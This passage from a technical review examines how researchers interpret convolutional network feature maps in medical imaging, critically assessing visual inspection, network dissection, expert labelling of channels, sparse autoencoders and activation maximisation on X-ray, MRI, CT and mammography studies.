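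*Deep Learning Assessment for Mining Important Medical Image Features of Various Modalities* (Apostolopoulos, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2022) covers the widest range of image types, from chest X-rays to heart scans and skin photographs. The researchers chose both the image and the feature maps at random, with nine maps for each layer shown. In chest X-rays, maps from early layers followed the skeleton and did not show what lay behind it. The researchers judged at least half of the features to have no medical importance and left open whether the rest were significant.

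| Study | Network | Data | Scans displayed | Who judged the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Molle and colleagues | 8 convolutional layers | 12,838 training images of skin lesions | Several examples | The researchers |
| Zong and colleagues | 4 convolutional layers | 320 prostate lesions, 201 patients | 1 in detail, 12 as averages | The researchers |
| *Classification of Lung Disease in Children by Using Lung Ultrasound Images* | Inception-v3 | 13,962 images, 62 children | 1 | The researchers; an expert paediatrician reviewed only the class heatmaps |
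| Sagar | 4 convolutional layers, 3D | Brain MRI from two research cohorts, 129 test scans | 1 | The researcher |
| Sherifi and colleagues | 8 convolutional layers | 76,515 training images of the retina | Number not given | The researchers |
| Apostolopoulos and colleagues | Modified VGG19 | 11 collections of several kinds | 1 per collection | The researchers |

These reports are less independent than they look, because all the researchers knew the edges-to-parts account from work on photographs, and Zong and colleagues cite Zeiler and Fergus's paper to support their own description. None of them asked a reader to sort feature maps without being told which layer each came from. Pooling also makes the later maps coarse, so their responses will look like isolated blobs whatever the network has learned.

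Some details fit the account poorly. The ultrasound figure stops at the fourth convolutional layer of a network that has dozens. In the standard Inception-v3, a cell in that layer depends on a patch 15 pixels wide, in an image 299 pixels wide. A patch that small can contain a piece of a bright streak or the edge of a bright spot. A B-line is a streak that runs down much of the image, so it is hard to see how a channel at this depth could respond to a B-line as such.

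Sagar trained networks with filters of several shapes and found their feature maps comparable, although their accuracy ranged from 63.5 to about 75 per cent. The maps' appearance therefore gave little indication of which network worked better. He had also trained a small network on computer models of vases, lamps and bottles, and its feature maps again became sparser and more localised with depth. It was 98 per cent accurate, but attribution maps highlighted arbitrary parts of the objects, and Sagar suspected that it had not learned the features he had hoped for.

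Two of the studies also report different findings about hair. Apostolopoulos and colleagues saw it in early maps of skin photographs and concluded that late layers tend not to respond to it, while Van Molle and colleagues found a hair channel in the last convolutional layer. The networks differed, so both may be right. But if one channel in 64 responds to hair, nine maps chosen at random will miss it about 87 per cent of the time.

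Apostolopoulos and colleagues make the bolder claim that the late maps they could not interpret may contain hidden biomarkers. By that reasoning, both recognisable and unrecognisable structures count in the network's favour, so no map could count against it.

### Measuring the maps

Azam, Montaha and colleagues (2023), in *Using feature maps to unpack the CNN ‘Black box’ theory*, replaced visual judgement with statistics. They took maps from three convolutional layers, for dermoscopy images and lung CT scans, and scored each map on 17 measures of shape and 6 of intensity. They then used analysis of variance to compare the scores between diagnostic classes. For each measure, the F-value compares the spread between class averages with the spread within classes, so a high value means the classes' maps differ clearly on that measure.

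For the CT scans, the last layer showed the largest differences between classes, as expected if class information builds up with depth. For the skin images, the highest average F-value came from the first layer, whose filters combine only neighbouring pixels, possibly because the classes differ in overall colour or brightness, which even a simple filter would register. F-values also can't establish whether the network uses these differences.

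Azam and colleagues trained and ran the model three times and found that most of the shape measures varied notably between runs. This matters when interpreting the 128 maps from Sherifi and colleagues, which all come from a single training run.

They also counted black maps, which made up 20 to 60 per cent of the total for skin and 2 to 20 per cent for CT. The ultrasound researchers took a blank map to mean that the channel's pattern was absent from the image. Zong and colleagues attributed blank maps to filters that had learned nothing, and tried to prevent them by making the random starting filters as different from one another as possible. A blank map from a single scan fits either explanation, but a channel whose filter learned nothing would stay blank across a large and varied set of scans.

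### Would an untrained network give the same early maps?

Outlines in a first-layer map are weak evidence of learning, because filters with random weights produce them too. None of the six studies that judged maps by eye reports running its scans through an untrained copy of the network.

In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues provide the best indirect evidence. They trained large standard networks and much smaller ones on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, starting from either random or ImageNet weights. They used canonical correlation analysis to measure how much each layer changed during training. This method takes the activations of two sets of channels on the same images and finds the weighted combinations of each set that correlate most strongly. A high score means the two sets carry much the same information.

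In ResNet-50, a large network, the first layer changed little during training. This was true even when the network started from random weights, so good filters inherited from ImageNet can't be the explanation. Raghu and colleagues also compared pairs of ResNet-50 networks with different starting weights. How similar their first layers were before training largely predicted how similar they were afterwards, with *R*² values of 0.75 and 0.84 in two such comparisons. Images of the trained filters still showed traces of the random starting weights.

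The small networks changed much more, but not towards the Gabor filters that networks trained on photographs typically have in their first layer. These striped filters respond to edges of a particular width and direction. One small network never developed them when trained from scratch, and when it started with Gabor filters from ImageNet, training erased some of them. Well-formed edge filters were evidently not essential for the retinal task, since this network's AUROC from a random start was 0.957, against 0.964 for ResNet-50.

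Van Molle, Zong, Sagar, Sherifi and the ultrasound researchers all trained from random weights, so their early maps can't be a product of ImageNet pretraining. Four of the five used small networks, in which training probably changed the early filters considerably. Training may have changed them less in the ultrasound study, because it used Inception-v3, one of the large networks that Raghu and colleagues tested.

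That study also contains a likely case of leftover randomness. The researchers reported that the first-layer filters they displayed encoded colours and coloured edges, which they thought might help physicians. But lung ultrasound images are normally grey, and they had converted theirs to three-colour format only to suit the network. In a grey image, the red, green and blue values of every pixel are identical. The loss therefore has the same gradient for the three corresponding numbers in a filter, so training changes all three by the same amount and preserves any initial differences between them. Unless the stored images had a tint, the colours in those filters came from the random values set before training.

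For networks that do start from ImageNet, the answer depends on the data. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, extended the comparison to five medical collections. They added a third kind of start, with random weights drawn to have the same average and spread in each layer as the ImageNet weights. This keeps the scale of the trained weights and discards the features. The results for ResNet-50 on two of the collections were as follows:

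| Collection | Images | Measure | Random start | ImageNet scale only | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 25,331 | Recall | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 224,316 | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |

The ImageNet features added almost nothing on the X-rays, which confirms Raghu and colleagues' finding, but they added a great deal on the skin images, which are fewer and more like photographs. When Matsoukas and colleagues transferred the weights one block at a time, every layer contributed a little on the smaller collections. Late maps from a fine-tuned skin network may therefore also show features learned from everyday photographs. This is an inference from accuracy, since Matsoukas and colleagues displayed no maps, but it makes the ImageNet version of the network a sensible control for late layers as well as early ones.

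### Lesion, brightness or position

Feature maps from late layers are most persuasive when they cover a lesion. The prostate study by Zong and colleagues has the clearest examples, but it also shows that a network can produce such maps and still misclassify the lesion. The study illustrated its maps with one malignant lesion, which the network classified correctly from three types of MRI image. The researchers then trained one version with a fourth input, a measure of how quickly contrast dye leaks from the blood vessels, and another with one of the original inputs removed. Both versions misclassified the lesion, although it was still visible in most of the last layer's maps.

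Zong and colleagues attributed the first error to a shift of activity towards the centre of the gland and the second to noisy maps with too little information about shape. Either explanation may be correct, but they formed both after seeing the result, and for a single lesion. The comparison does show that a lesion can be plainly visible in the maps of a network that misclassifies it. This is unsurprising because every training patch contained a lesion, and the network had to learn which ones were malignant. A channel that responded equally to all lesions would show them clearly in its maps without contributing to that distinction.

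The match could also come from the lesion's position in the patch. Zong and colleagues cropped each training patch, 30 to 34 millimetres wide, around a point that marked the lesion, so the network never had to locate it. A response fixed at the centre of the patch would always land on the lesion. One of their later results counts against this explanation, because class heatmaps for larger patches highlighted two separate lesions in the same patient, which a fixed central response could not do.

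Brightness is harder to rule out, because the lesion in their example was dark on two of the three input images, and they describe the fourth layer's average as focused on a suspicious area of low signal. A channel that responded to any dark spot of about the right size would fit this description. Averaging is also a problem because it weights every channel equally, while the later layers do not.

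The same doubt applies to the ultrasound maps. B-lines occur in healthy babies in their first months as well as in babies with bronchiolitis, and the researchers report that their network misclassified some healthy infants for this reason. Comparing maps from one of those infants with the maps from the sick child would have shown whether any late channel distinguished the two.

A simple first test of whether a feature map shows only brightness is to shrink the scan to the size of the map, invert it if the lesion is dark, and compare the two. If the shrunken scan matches the map as well as the radiologist's outline of the lesion does, the map is not evidence that the network has detected anything beyond brightness. Azam and colleagues made a related comparison of their maps with the original images, using a structural similarity index where 1 means identical. The scores for skin ranged from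 0.01 to 0.84, so some maps were close to copies of the photograph.

### Where inspection by eye is useful

Inspecting feature maps works best for finding artefacts that shouldn't be there. A single map with clear activation over a ruler shows that a channel can respond to rulers, even if nobody suspected this beforehand. Van Molle and colleagues rightly advised checking whether such artefacts are more common in one class of the training images, but they gave no counts for their own data. Their maps could not show whether the ruler channel affected the diagnosis, or whether it responded equally to other straight, dark marks.

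Failing to find a channel for a feature is much weaker evidence than finding one. No single channel marked globules or dots, but this doesn't show that the network ignored them. It could represent them through several channels together, none of which shows a recognisable pattern on its own.

Feature maps can also suggest what to test next, although researchers seldom use them this way. Sherifi and colleagues' network labelled 1,137 images as showing drusen, small deposits beneath the retina, but 285 of them did not. The researchers wondered whether the network lost fine detail as its maps shrank to 14 × 14 cells, but they did not test this. They could find the late channels that are most active on correctly labelled drusen images and measure the same channels on the 285 mislabelled images. If a channel also responded strongly to these, something other than drusen would be activating it, and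 the images might show what it is.

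## Channels checked against annotations and named by experts

Naming a structure by eye doesn't measure how closely a feature map matches it. If people have already outlined the structure in many images, software can measure the match for every channel, including those nobody would have picked for a figure. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known procedure for this, and medical researchers have since applied it to chest X-rays and brain MRI. For mammograms and spine CT, other groups kept part of the procedure but asked experts to name what the channels represent.

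### How network dissection scores a channel

The procedure needs a trained network and a set of images with labelled regions. Bau and colleagues combined several public collections of photographs, with labels for objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Each channel then goes through the same steps:

1. Run every image through the network and collect the channel's activations from every cell of every map.
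2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation and keep the area above the threshold. This area is the channel's mask, *M*.
4. For each concept, compare the mask with the annotated region, *L*, and compute one IoU over the whole dataset: Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|.
5. Call the channel a detector of the concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, keep only the label with the highest score.

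A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a mask and a box each cover 100 pixels and share 8 of them. Together they cover 192 pixels, so the IoU is 8/192, or about 0.042, and the channel passes. Yet 92 per cent of the mask lies outside the box, and most people would say that the two do not match. The example channels on Bau and colleagues' project page score between about 0.09 and 0.29. For two regions of equal size, an IoU of 0.29 means that 45 per cent of each region overlaps the other.

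The threshold is still well above chance for many concepts. If an annotation covers 10 per cent of each image and the mask falls at random, the IoU is only about 0.005. But the threshold can be too high for large structures. If a structure takes up 15 per cent of every image and the mask is limited to 0.5 per cent of all positions, even a perfect detector would score no more than 0.033 and fail. Scores for different concepts are therefore hard to compare. Comparing two networks on the same annotations is safer, and Bau and colleagues designed the method for this. They report that moving the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

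Crowd workers also judged the labels for the channels of one network that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels, against 82 per cent of the human ones, partly because the annotations had few suitable names for simple patterns.

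Another of their experiments tested whether random mixtures of channels would look as meaningful as single channels. They replaced the 256 channels of a layer with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, so individual channels are evidently special in some way, at least in that network. But a network adjusted to read the mixtures would classify images exactly as well as before, so the number of detectors doesn't indicate how accurate a network is.

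### Chest X-rays and brain tumours

In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) found the same separation between detectors and accuracy in medical networks. They dissected several versions of DenseNet-121 with the original limits of 0.5 per cent and 0.04. Their annotations were boxes around eight kinds of finding in NIH X-rays, and outlines of findings, lungs and devices in a COVID-19 collection.

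Two of the networks were trained on CheXpert, one with an ordinary loss and one with a weighted loss. The weighted loss multiplies the penalty for missing a finding by the ratio of negative to positive labels, so rare findings count for more. The weighted network had 100 detectors and the ordinary one 65. It had three times as many consolidation detectors and markedly more pneumonia detectors, but its classification AUROC was no better. Khakzar and colleagues concluded that the weighted network was more interpretable, which is fair if interpretability means the number of labelled channels. They report no repeated training runs, although Bau and colleagues had found similar counts when they retrained a network from different random weights.

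A more serious concern is that they computed the IoU only over X-rays that contain the finding. A channel that responds to every heart, enlarged or normal, will respond inside the box on each X-ray with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), but its responses to normal hearts are never counted. It could therefore count as a cardiomegaly detector even if it responds to both equally. Bau and colleagues' version is stricter because it includes images with other labels of the same category, so responses to horses lower a channel's score for "dog".

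When Khakzar and colleagues trained a network only to separate healthy from unhealthy X-rays, with an ordinary loss, most of its detectors were for cardiomegaly or a closely related label. They inferred that an enlarged heart is easy to learn. But the channels may simply respond to hearts, whether or not they are enlarged, and running them on normal X-rays would show whether they do.

Khakzar and colleagues also followed networks as they learned to score the severity of COVID-19. The networks had more detectors overall later in training than at the start, with more for consolidation and ground-glass opacity (a faint haze in the lung) and fewer for the left lung. The researchers took the increase as evidence that the networks were learning patterns of disease. But both networks had already been pretrained, one on ImageNet and the other on CheXpert, so the comparison shows only what the severity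 training added. It doesn't show how many detectors a network with random weights would have under so lenient a threshold.

For explaining single predictions, Khakzar and colleagues warned against picking the brightest maps, because a highly activated map need not contribute to the output. They used integrated gradients instead. This method scales the activations up from zero to their recorded values and adds up the effect on the output *f* along the way. For activation *a*ᵢ the contribution is

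*s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*α***a**)/∂*a*ᵢ d*α*

and a channel's contribution is the sum of |*s*ᵢ| over its cells. In the severe cases they displayed, the largest contributor was always a channel labelled as consolidation. The absolute values hide direction, however, so a channel that lowered the severity score would rank as high as one that raised it by the same amount.

A follow-up, *Analyzing the Effects of Handling Data Imbalance on Learned Features* (Khakzar, Li and colleagues, 2022), compared an ordinary loss with three alternatives meant to correct for rare findings. It used a looser criterion, counting a channel as active over a finding if any connected patch of strong activation touched the annotated box, with no minimum overlap. AUROC was again much the same, but the average number of active channels was higher with the alternative losses in every comparison. In a ResNet-50 trained on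 all the findings, the average rose from 328 per X-ray to between 390 and 570.

Chance alone could produce counts of this size. The last maps of ResNet-50 have 7 × 7 cells, and the researchers kept the top 4 per cent of activations, or about two cells per map. If those two cells fell at random and the box covered four cells, about 16 per cent of channels would overlap it, or about 320 of the layer's 2,048. Real boxes vary in size and real activations cluster, so this estimate is rough. But it suggests that the increase needs a comparison with shuffled boxes before anyone attributes it to better representation of disease.

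Networks that outline tumours are a different case, because they learn from annotated regions. Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, dissected three such networks trained on MRI slices of gliomas. Some channels matched the whole tumour and others the swelling around it, which is not very surprising in networks trained to outline those regions. Other channels seemed to pick out white and grey matter, which nobody had labelled. That would be more interesting, but the researchers had no annotations to score these channels against and identified them by eye.

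Natekar and colleagues kept the top 1 per cent of activations because this gave the best-looking masks and the best overlap where they could measure it. They then removed speckle and kept only the largest connected region inside the brain. This makes the masks look clean, but if a channel responded to both a tumour and a smaller structure elsewhere, its mask would show only the tumour. Natekar and colleagues do not report how many channels matched nothing.

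### Asking experts for the names

Network dissection can only identify concepts that annotators have outlined. Experts can recognise other concepts, but they can't look at thousands of channels, so researchers have to choose which channels to show them.

In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018), Wu, Peck and colleagues showed 134 channels from four networks to two breast radiologists and a medical physicist. The networks had learned only to tell whether a patch of mammogram contained cancer. For each channel, the readers saw the patches that activated it most, with the active area highlighted, and could open the whole mammogram for context. The features they named included masses with spiky edges, several kinds of calcification, dense tissue and the chest muscle. Many of these names correspond to terms in BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary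 of breast radiology. Some channels had no clear connection with cancer, and others responded to a mixture of masses and calcifications, but the study doesn't report how many of each there were. The researchers had picked some channels because their top patches mostly showed cancer and drawn the rest at random, so the share of meaningful channels in the networks as a whole is unknown.

Several of the same researchers then tried a selection rule based on the network's output. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, fine-tuned ResNet-152 to classify patches as normal, benign or malignant. They defined a channel's influence on a decision as

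influence = maximum activation on the image × the channel's weight for that class

A radiologist and a medical physicist examined 60 of the 2,048 channels in the last convolutional layer, the 20 that were most often influential for each class. At least one of the two experts named a medical phenomenon in 45 of them. The names included "benign vascular calcifications" and the edge of a mass with a well-defined margin, although the training labels contained nothing so specific.

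Selecting channels by influence is better than selecting them by appearance, because only channels with substantial weight in the network's decision qualify. The 60 channels also covered a good part of what the network used. They made up 59 per cent of the eight most influential channels per image for normal tissue, 70 per cent for benign findings and 76 per cent for malignant ones. The figure of 45 out of 60 applies only to the most influential 3 per cent of channels and can't be extended to the other 1,988.

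The influence formula also favours channels with small, intense responses. Like DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 averages each map before applying the weight. For example, one map of 49 cells might have the value 20 in a single cell and zero elsewhere, while another with the same weight has the value 5 everywhere. By the influence formula, the first is four times as important, but the second adds about 12 times as much to the score. The experts therefore saw more channels with the small, intense responses that calcifications would produce, and fewer with the diffuse responses that tissue density might produce.

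"At least one expert" is also a generous criterion. Two readers who each independently named half the channels would together name 75 per cent, or exactly 45 out of 60. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed, and they didn't include a control in which the experts saw randomly grouped patches. Mammograms of patients with breast lesions contain many nameable phenomena, so a reader who has to describe what a set of patches has in common may find something in any set.

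DeepMiner also used the channel names to explain single predictions. The network classified one benign mass as malignant, and the most influential channel was labelled "calcified vessels", a harmless finding. This suggests where the network went wrong, but not why a channel for a harmless finding should raise the score for cancer. The channel may also respond to something the experts did not see among its top patches. Across all the held-out images, the name of the most influential channel had a word-similarity score of 0.627 with the radiologist's report. This figure is hard to interpret without the score for mismatched reports, which would share much of the same vocabulary.

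In *Interpretable Vertebral Fracture Diagnosis*, Engstler, Keicher and colleagues (2022) used CT scans of the spine and a 3D network with 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. They set a threshold for each channel at its top 0.5 per cent of activations, then ranked the channels by the share of fractured vertebrae in which they exceeded it anywhere. They showed the first ten to two clinicians, who could interpret seven. Most of these were active around the endplates, the upper and lower surfaces of a vertebra, which change shape in severe fractures. Some were also active in the discs or a neighbouring vertebra. The other three had either no activation above the threshold or scattered activation with no pattern, and the researchers disregarded them because they were a minority.

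Like the chest X-ray scores, this ranking leaves out healthy cases, so a channel that responded to the endplates of every vertebra would come first with a perfect score. The clinicians also saw only fractured examples. As in the prostate study, even a response at a fixed position could land on the right structure, because the researchers had centred each block of scan on a vertebra and aligned it with the spine. Clinicians can confirm that an endplate is a sensible place to look for a fracture, but they would need to see healthy vertebrae too to judge whether the channel distinguishes a collapsed endplate from a normal one.

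One of their observations is more favourable to the method. Networks trained on the smaller of two datasets had an average AUROC of 0.845, and their channels showed no discernible pattern. With more data, AUROC on the same test set rose to 0.962 and patterns appeared. Recognisable channels and accuracy improved together here, unlike in the chest X-ray comparison.

### Mixed channels, shared concepts and actual use

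A correct label may still be incomplete, because network dissection keeps only one name per channel. A channel that responds to both masses and calcifications, which researchers would call polysemantic, is listed under whichever scores higher. If that is calcification, a reader of a clinical explanation would see "calcification" beside a patch that activated the channel because of a mass.

The opposite problem is that many channels may share one concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that up to 37 channels of a ResNet trained on photographs can be labelled "airplane", while only about a quarter of the annotated concepts match any channel. The paper also criticises the 0.04 threshold as unexplained and proposes a stricter definition, under which part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept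 is present and if removing or altering it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction.

Overlap with an annotation can satisfy only the first condition. Evidence for the second usually comes from ablation. Freiesleben reports that when Zhou and colleagues silenced single channels in networks trained on photographs, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8 per cent on average and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben finds this unimpressive and infers that removing all 37 airplane channels would probably make little difference.

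That inference is doubtful. If 37 channels carry overlapping information, the other 36 can compensate when one is removed, and removing all 37 might do far more damage than any single removal suggests. Only removing them together would settle the question. A small effect from removing one channel is good evidence that the concept does not reside in that channel alone, but weak evidence that it does not reside in the group.

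The researchers in the medical studies described so far did not silence the channels they had named. A researcher could start with Khakzar and colleagues' consolidation detectors, silencing all of them and measuring the loss of AUROC for consolidation and for the other findings, then repeat the experiment with an equal number of equally active channels with other labels. If the label is right and the network uses these channels to detect consolidation, the AUROC for consolidation should fall more than the AUROC for other findings in the first experiment, and it should fall much less in the second.

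### Splitting activations into sparse features

If a network has more concepts to store than channels to store them in, concepts have to share channels. This hypothesis, called superposition, would explain why single channels give mixed responses, and it implies that the concepts may be recoverable from combinations of channels. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, searched for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small additional network that rewrites a list of activations **x** as a much longer list **z**, in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and then reconstructs the original list as **x̂**. Its loss is

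*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ*‖**z**‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second pushes the entries of **z** towards zero, with a strength *λ* that the researcher chooses. Each entry is a sparse feature that ideally responds to one concept.

MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and reports, summarises an X-ray as 512 numbers. Renzulli and colleagues converted these into 8,192 sparse features, 30 per cent of which were never active. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, named each feature from the X-rays that activated it most. It then had to use the name to tell activating X-rays from others, a task on which chance accuracy is 50 per cent. Its accuracy exceeded 70 per cent for 21 sparse features with different names, compared with two of the original 512 numbers.

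The comparison looks less decisive given the different numbers of candidates. If MedGemma tested all the active features, 21 out of about 5,700 is 0.37 per cent, and two out of 512 is 0.39 per cent. The researchers also plotted the full distribution of accuracies, which corrects for the different totals, and the sparse features had an advantage at the high end. A second measure, based on how evenly each unit's correlations spread over 14 chest labels, improved only from 2.38 to 2.25 bits, equivalent to a drop from 5.2 equally correlated labels per unit to 4.8.

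Some of the features with the best names still mix separate concepts or overlap with one another. One is named "cardiac device placement and associated pulmonary edema", which combines a device with a disease, and four of the 21 are variants of fluid around the right lung. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to validate the names.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of two large networks for 909,873 CT and MRI slices and, as a control, on the outputs of a copy of one network with random weights. The autoencoders reconstructed the untrained copy's outputs almost as well, with an *R*² of up to 0.915 against 0.941 for the trained version. But the sparse features learned from the untrained copy predicted the anatomy in a slice poorly, with an AUROC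 of 0.65 at best. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that sparse features are meaningful.

With the trained networks, the features carried anatomical information. For one network, ten features recovered 87.8 per cent of the original AUROC of 0.907. Because guessing gives 0.5, this is about 73 per cent of the improvement over chance. MedGemma also picked the right description out of five for 83 of the 100 most consistent features in one network and 70 in the other. The better result came from DINOv3, a general-purpose transformer rather than a CNN. The dataset excluded diseased cases and no clinician checked the names, so these results apply to organs and scan types and do not show whether sparse features separate one lesion from another.

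Experts have been more involved in pathology. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) describes earlier work in which pathologists interpreted sparse features to audit and steer a network for tissue slides. Other researchers linked features to cell counts and did not find the same features in a network trained on everyday images. Each of these studies examined one model.

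*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) has the most relevant results for convolutional feature maps because its autoencoder worked on every cell of the last layer. The autoencoder split the 2,048 activations in each cell into 16,384 sparse features, which gives each feature its own map. For masses and for suspicious calcifications, Nakka took the ten features with the highest average activation on mammograms with that finding and compared their brightest areas with radiologists' boxes. A match required an IoU of 0.25, a much stricter threshold than 0.04.

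On an example image, Nakka judged the calcification features well aligned with the lesion and the mass features poorly aligned. Across the dataset, however, average precision (1 is perfect detection) was higher for the mass features, with a mean of 0.17 over the ten mass features and 0.11 over the ten calcification features. Four mass features scored about 0.3 and three scored zero.

Nakka also tested whether the network uses these features. In several cases, keeping only about ten restored nearly the original AUROC, and removing more than ten of the top features made it fall sharply. The studies of ordinary channels lack this kind of experiment. But ranking features by average activation also selects those that are strong in every image. One of the top calcification features responded to background and was active whether or not there were calcifications. Removing the strongest parts of a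 signal may disrupt a network whatever they represent, and Nakka reports no comparison in which equally strong features with other meanings were removed. The study also did not run the same overlap test on the 2,048 original channels, so we can't tell from it whether the sparse features locate lesions any better.

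## Images synthesised to excite a channel

A channel name based on annotations or an expert's judgement is limited by the scans used to choose it. If every mammogram that strongly activates a channel shows both a mass and calcifications, looking at more of them won't separate the effects of the two. Carloni (2025), in *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, gives an everyday example in which the top photographs all contain a cat and a basketball, so nobody can tell which the unit responds to. Researchers synthesise images to avoid this problem. The software starts from noise instead of a scan, so in principle it adds only what raises the channel's activation.

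### Training in reverse

The method, called activation maximisation, reverses training, so the weights stay fixed and the software adjusts the image. It runs the image, *x*, through the network and records the activation *f*(*x*) of the chosen channel. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, then shows for every pixel whether making it brighter would raise or lower the activation, and by how much. The software changes all the pixels a little in the helpful direction and repeats:

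*x* := *x* + *η* · ∂*f*/∂*x*

where *η* sets the size of the step. After a few hundred or a few thousand rounds the activation levels off, and the final *x* is the synthesised image.

For a channel, *f* is usually the sum or average of its whole feature map. Each copy of a pattern that activates the channel adds to *f*, so the image tends to fill with copies. An image covered in circles therefore doesn't mean that many circles are needed to activate the channel, or that the training scans contained many.

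The search also has no single answer. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that the problem is generally non-convex, meaning that the activation can have many separate peaks, and climbing the slope leads to a nearby peak that may not be the highest. Carloni ran the procedure six times for each of several classes of photograph, with the same settings and the same starting noise, and still got six somewhat different images per class. He considers the variation useful because each image shows a little more of what the unit responds to. However, a paper with one image per channel shows only one of an unknown number of peaks.

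### Why the plain method produces noise

Without further constraints, the synthesised image usually looks like fine-grained static. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares it to adversarial examples, images with changes that people barely notice but that alter a network's output.

Small changes to many pixels can raise the activation more than large changes to a few, which explains much of the static in these images. Take a brain slice of 140 × 192 pixels, which has 26,880 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Suppose that raising any one pixel from 0 to 1 would change the activation by 0.01, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. If the software shifts every pixel by only 0.01 in whichever direction raises the activation, the activation rises by 26,880 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2.7. To get the same rise from a visible spot of 100 pixels, the software would have to change each of them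 by 2.7, which is more than the brightness scale allows.

Training does little to prevent the network from responding strongly to images that look like static. It fits the network's responses to real scans, none of which look like static, so the loss doesn't penalise such a response.

Researchers therefore add a penalty, *R*, for images with unwanted properties, and look for the image

*x*\* = argmax [*f*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)]

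where *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) mentions penalties on extreme pixel values and on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels reading 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, and a row reading 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Suppose the first row gives an activation of 10 and the second an activation of 8. With *λ* at 0.1, the striped row wins by 9.5 to 7.9. With *λ* at 1, the single edge wins by 7 to 5. The network is the same in both cases, and the researcher's choice of *λ* decides which picture appears.

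Other methods alter the image between steps. Blurring removes fine detail before it can build up. Jitter usually shifts the image by a few pixels at random. Fine static often activates the channel only when it lines up exactly with the grid on which the network samples the image. A one-pixel shift swaps light and dark in stripes one pixel wide, so one step undoes the last, but it hardly changes a broad shape. Random rotation, resizing and cropping similarly favour patterns that activate the channel at several angles and sizes.

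A newer approach represents the image as a sum of striped patterns of every width and direction. Each pattern has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its bright stripes. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses one such method, MACO, which fixes the magnitudes and changes only the phases. This prevents static, which would need far more of the finest stripes than the fixed magnitudes allow.

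All these constraints make the picture easier to read by excluding patterns that a human wouldn't recognise, whether or not the network relies on them. If a channel responds to fine texture, such as the grain of a particular scanner, blurring will remove the feature that the researcher needed to find.

### Brain scans with known lesions

Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, tested the method on brain MRI, using artificial lesions so that the right answer was known in advance. They took 136,080 flat slices from 3D scans of 1,854 mostly healthy people in UK Biobank, a large British research collection, and made two datasets from them. In one, they added round lesions with blurred edges to about half the slices, and in the other, square lesions with sharp edges. They trained one network on each dataset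 to separate altered slices from unaltered ones, and a third to tell women from men using the complete 3D scans.

All three networks had the same basic design, with five convolutional layers of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 64 channels. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, was 99.61 per cent for round lesions, 99.35 per cent for square lesions and 92.22 per cent for sex.

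Eitel and colleagues then synthesised images for individual channels, starting from noise with *λ* fixed at 10. They showed three randomly chosen channels from each layer of each network, which is fairer than choosing the clearest images. In the first layer, the images for all three networks showed wavy stripes at various angles and widths. Those for the round-lesion network also showed small dots, and those for the square-lesion network showed short straight marks. Some images stayed almost uniform.

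Lesion-like shapes began to appear in the second layer, as round spots and dents for the round-lesion network and square spots for the square-lesion network. They were clear by the third layer, where one image from the square-lesion network was full of rectangles of different sizes, most of them nearly square, and one from the round-lesion network looked like a honeycomb. In the fourth and fifth layers the patterns became more intricate but still had sharp edges for square lesions and soft edges for round ones. The sex-classification network produced blurrier images in the third layer, and Eitel and colleagues found its deeper patterns hard to interpret.

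They also varied the regularisation for one fifth-layer channel of the square-lesion network. They use "jitter" for random changes of brightness and "translation" for random shifts.

| Operation | Effect on the synthesised image |
|---|---|
| Brightness change ("jitter") | Altered contrast; a brighter image at high settings |
| Rotation | Marks at the borders, and less brightness along them |
| Translation | Marks at the borders and a denser pattern |
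| Resizing | Marks at the borders and a sharper pattern |
| Random crop, then resizing | A strongly magnified, smoother pattern |
| Total variation denoising | Light smoothing, mostly where contrast is high |
| Switching bilateral filter, which replaces noisy pixels and preserves edges | Smoothing that the researchers found too drastic |

Eitel and colleagues suggest that the second-layer images may contain information about lesion size. But if a routine cropping setting can magnify the pattern, nobody can read a lesion's size from the image without knowing how the software made it.

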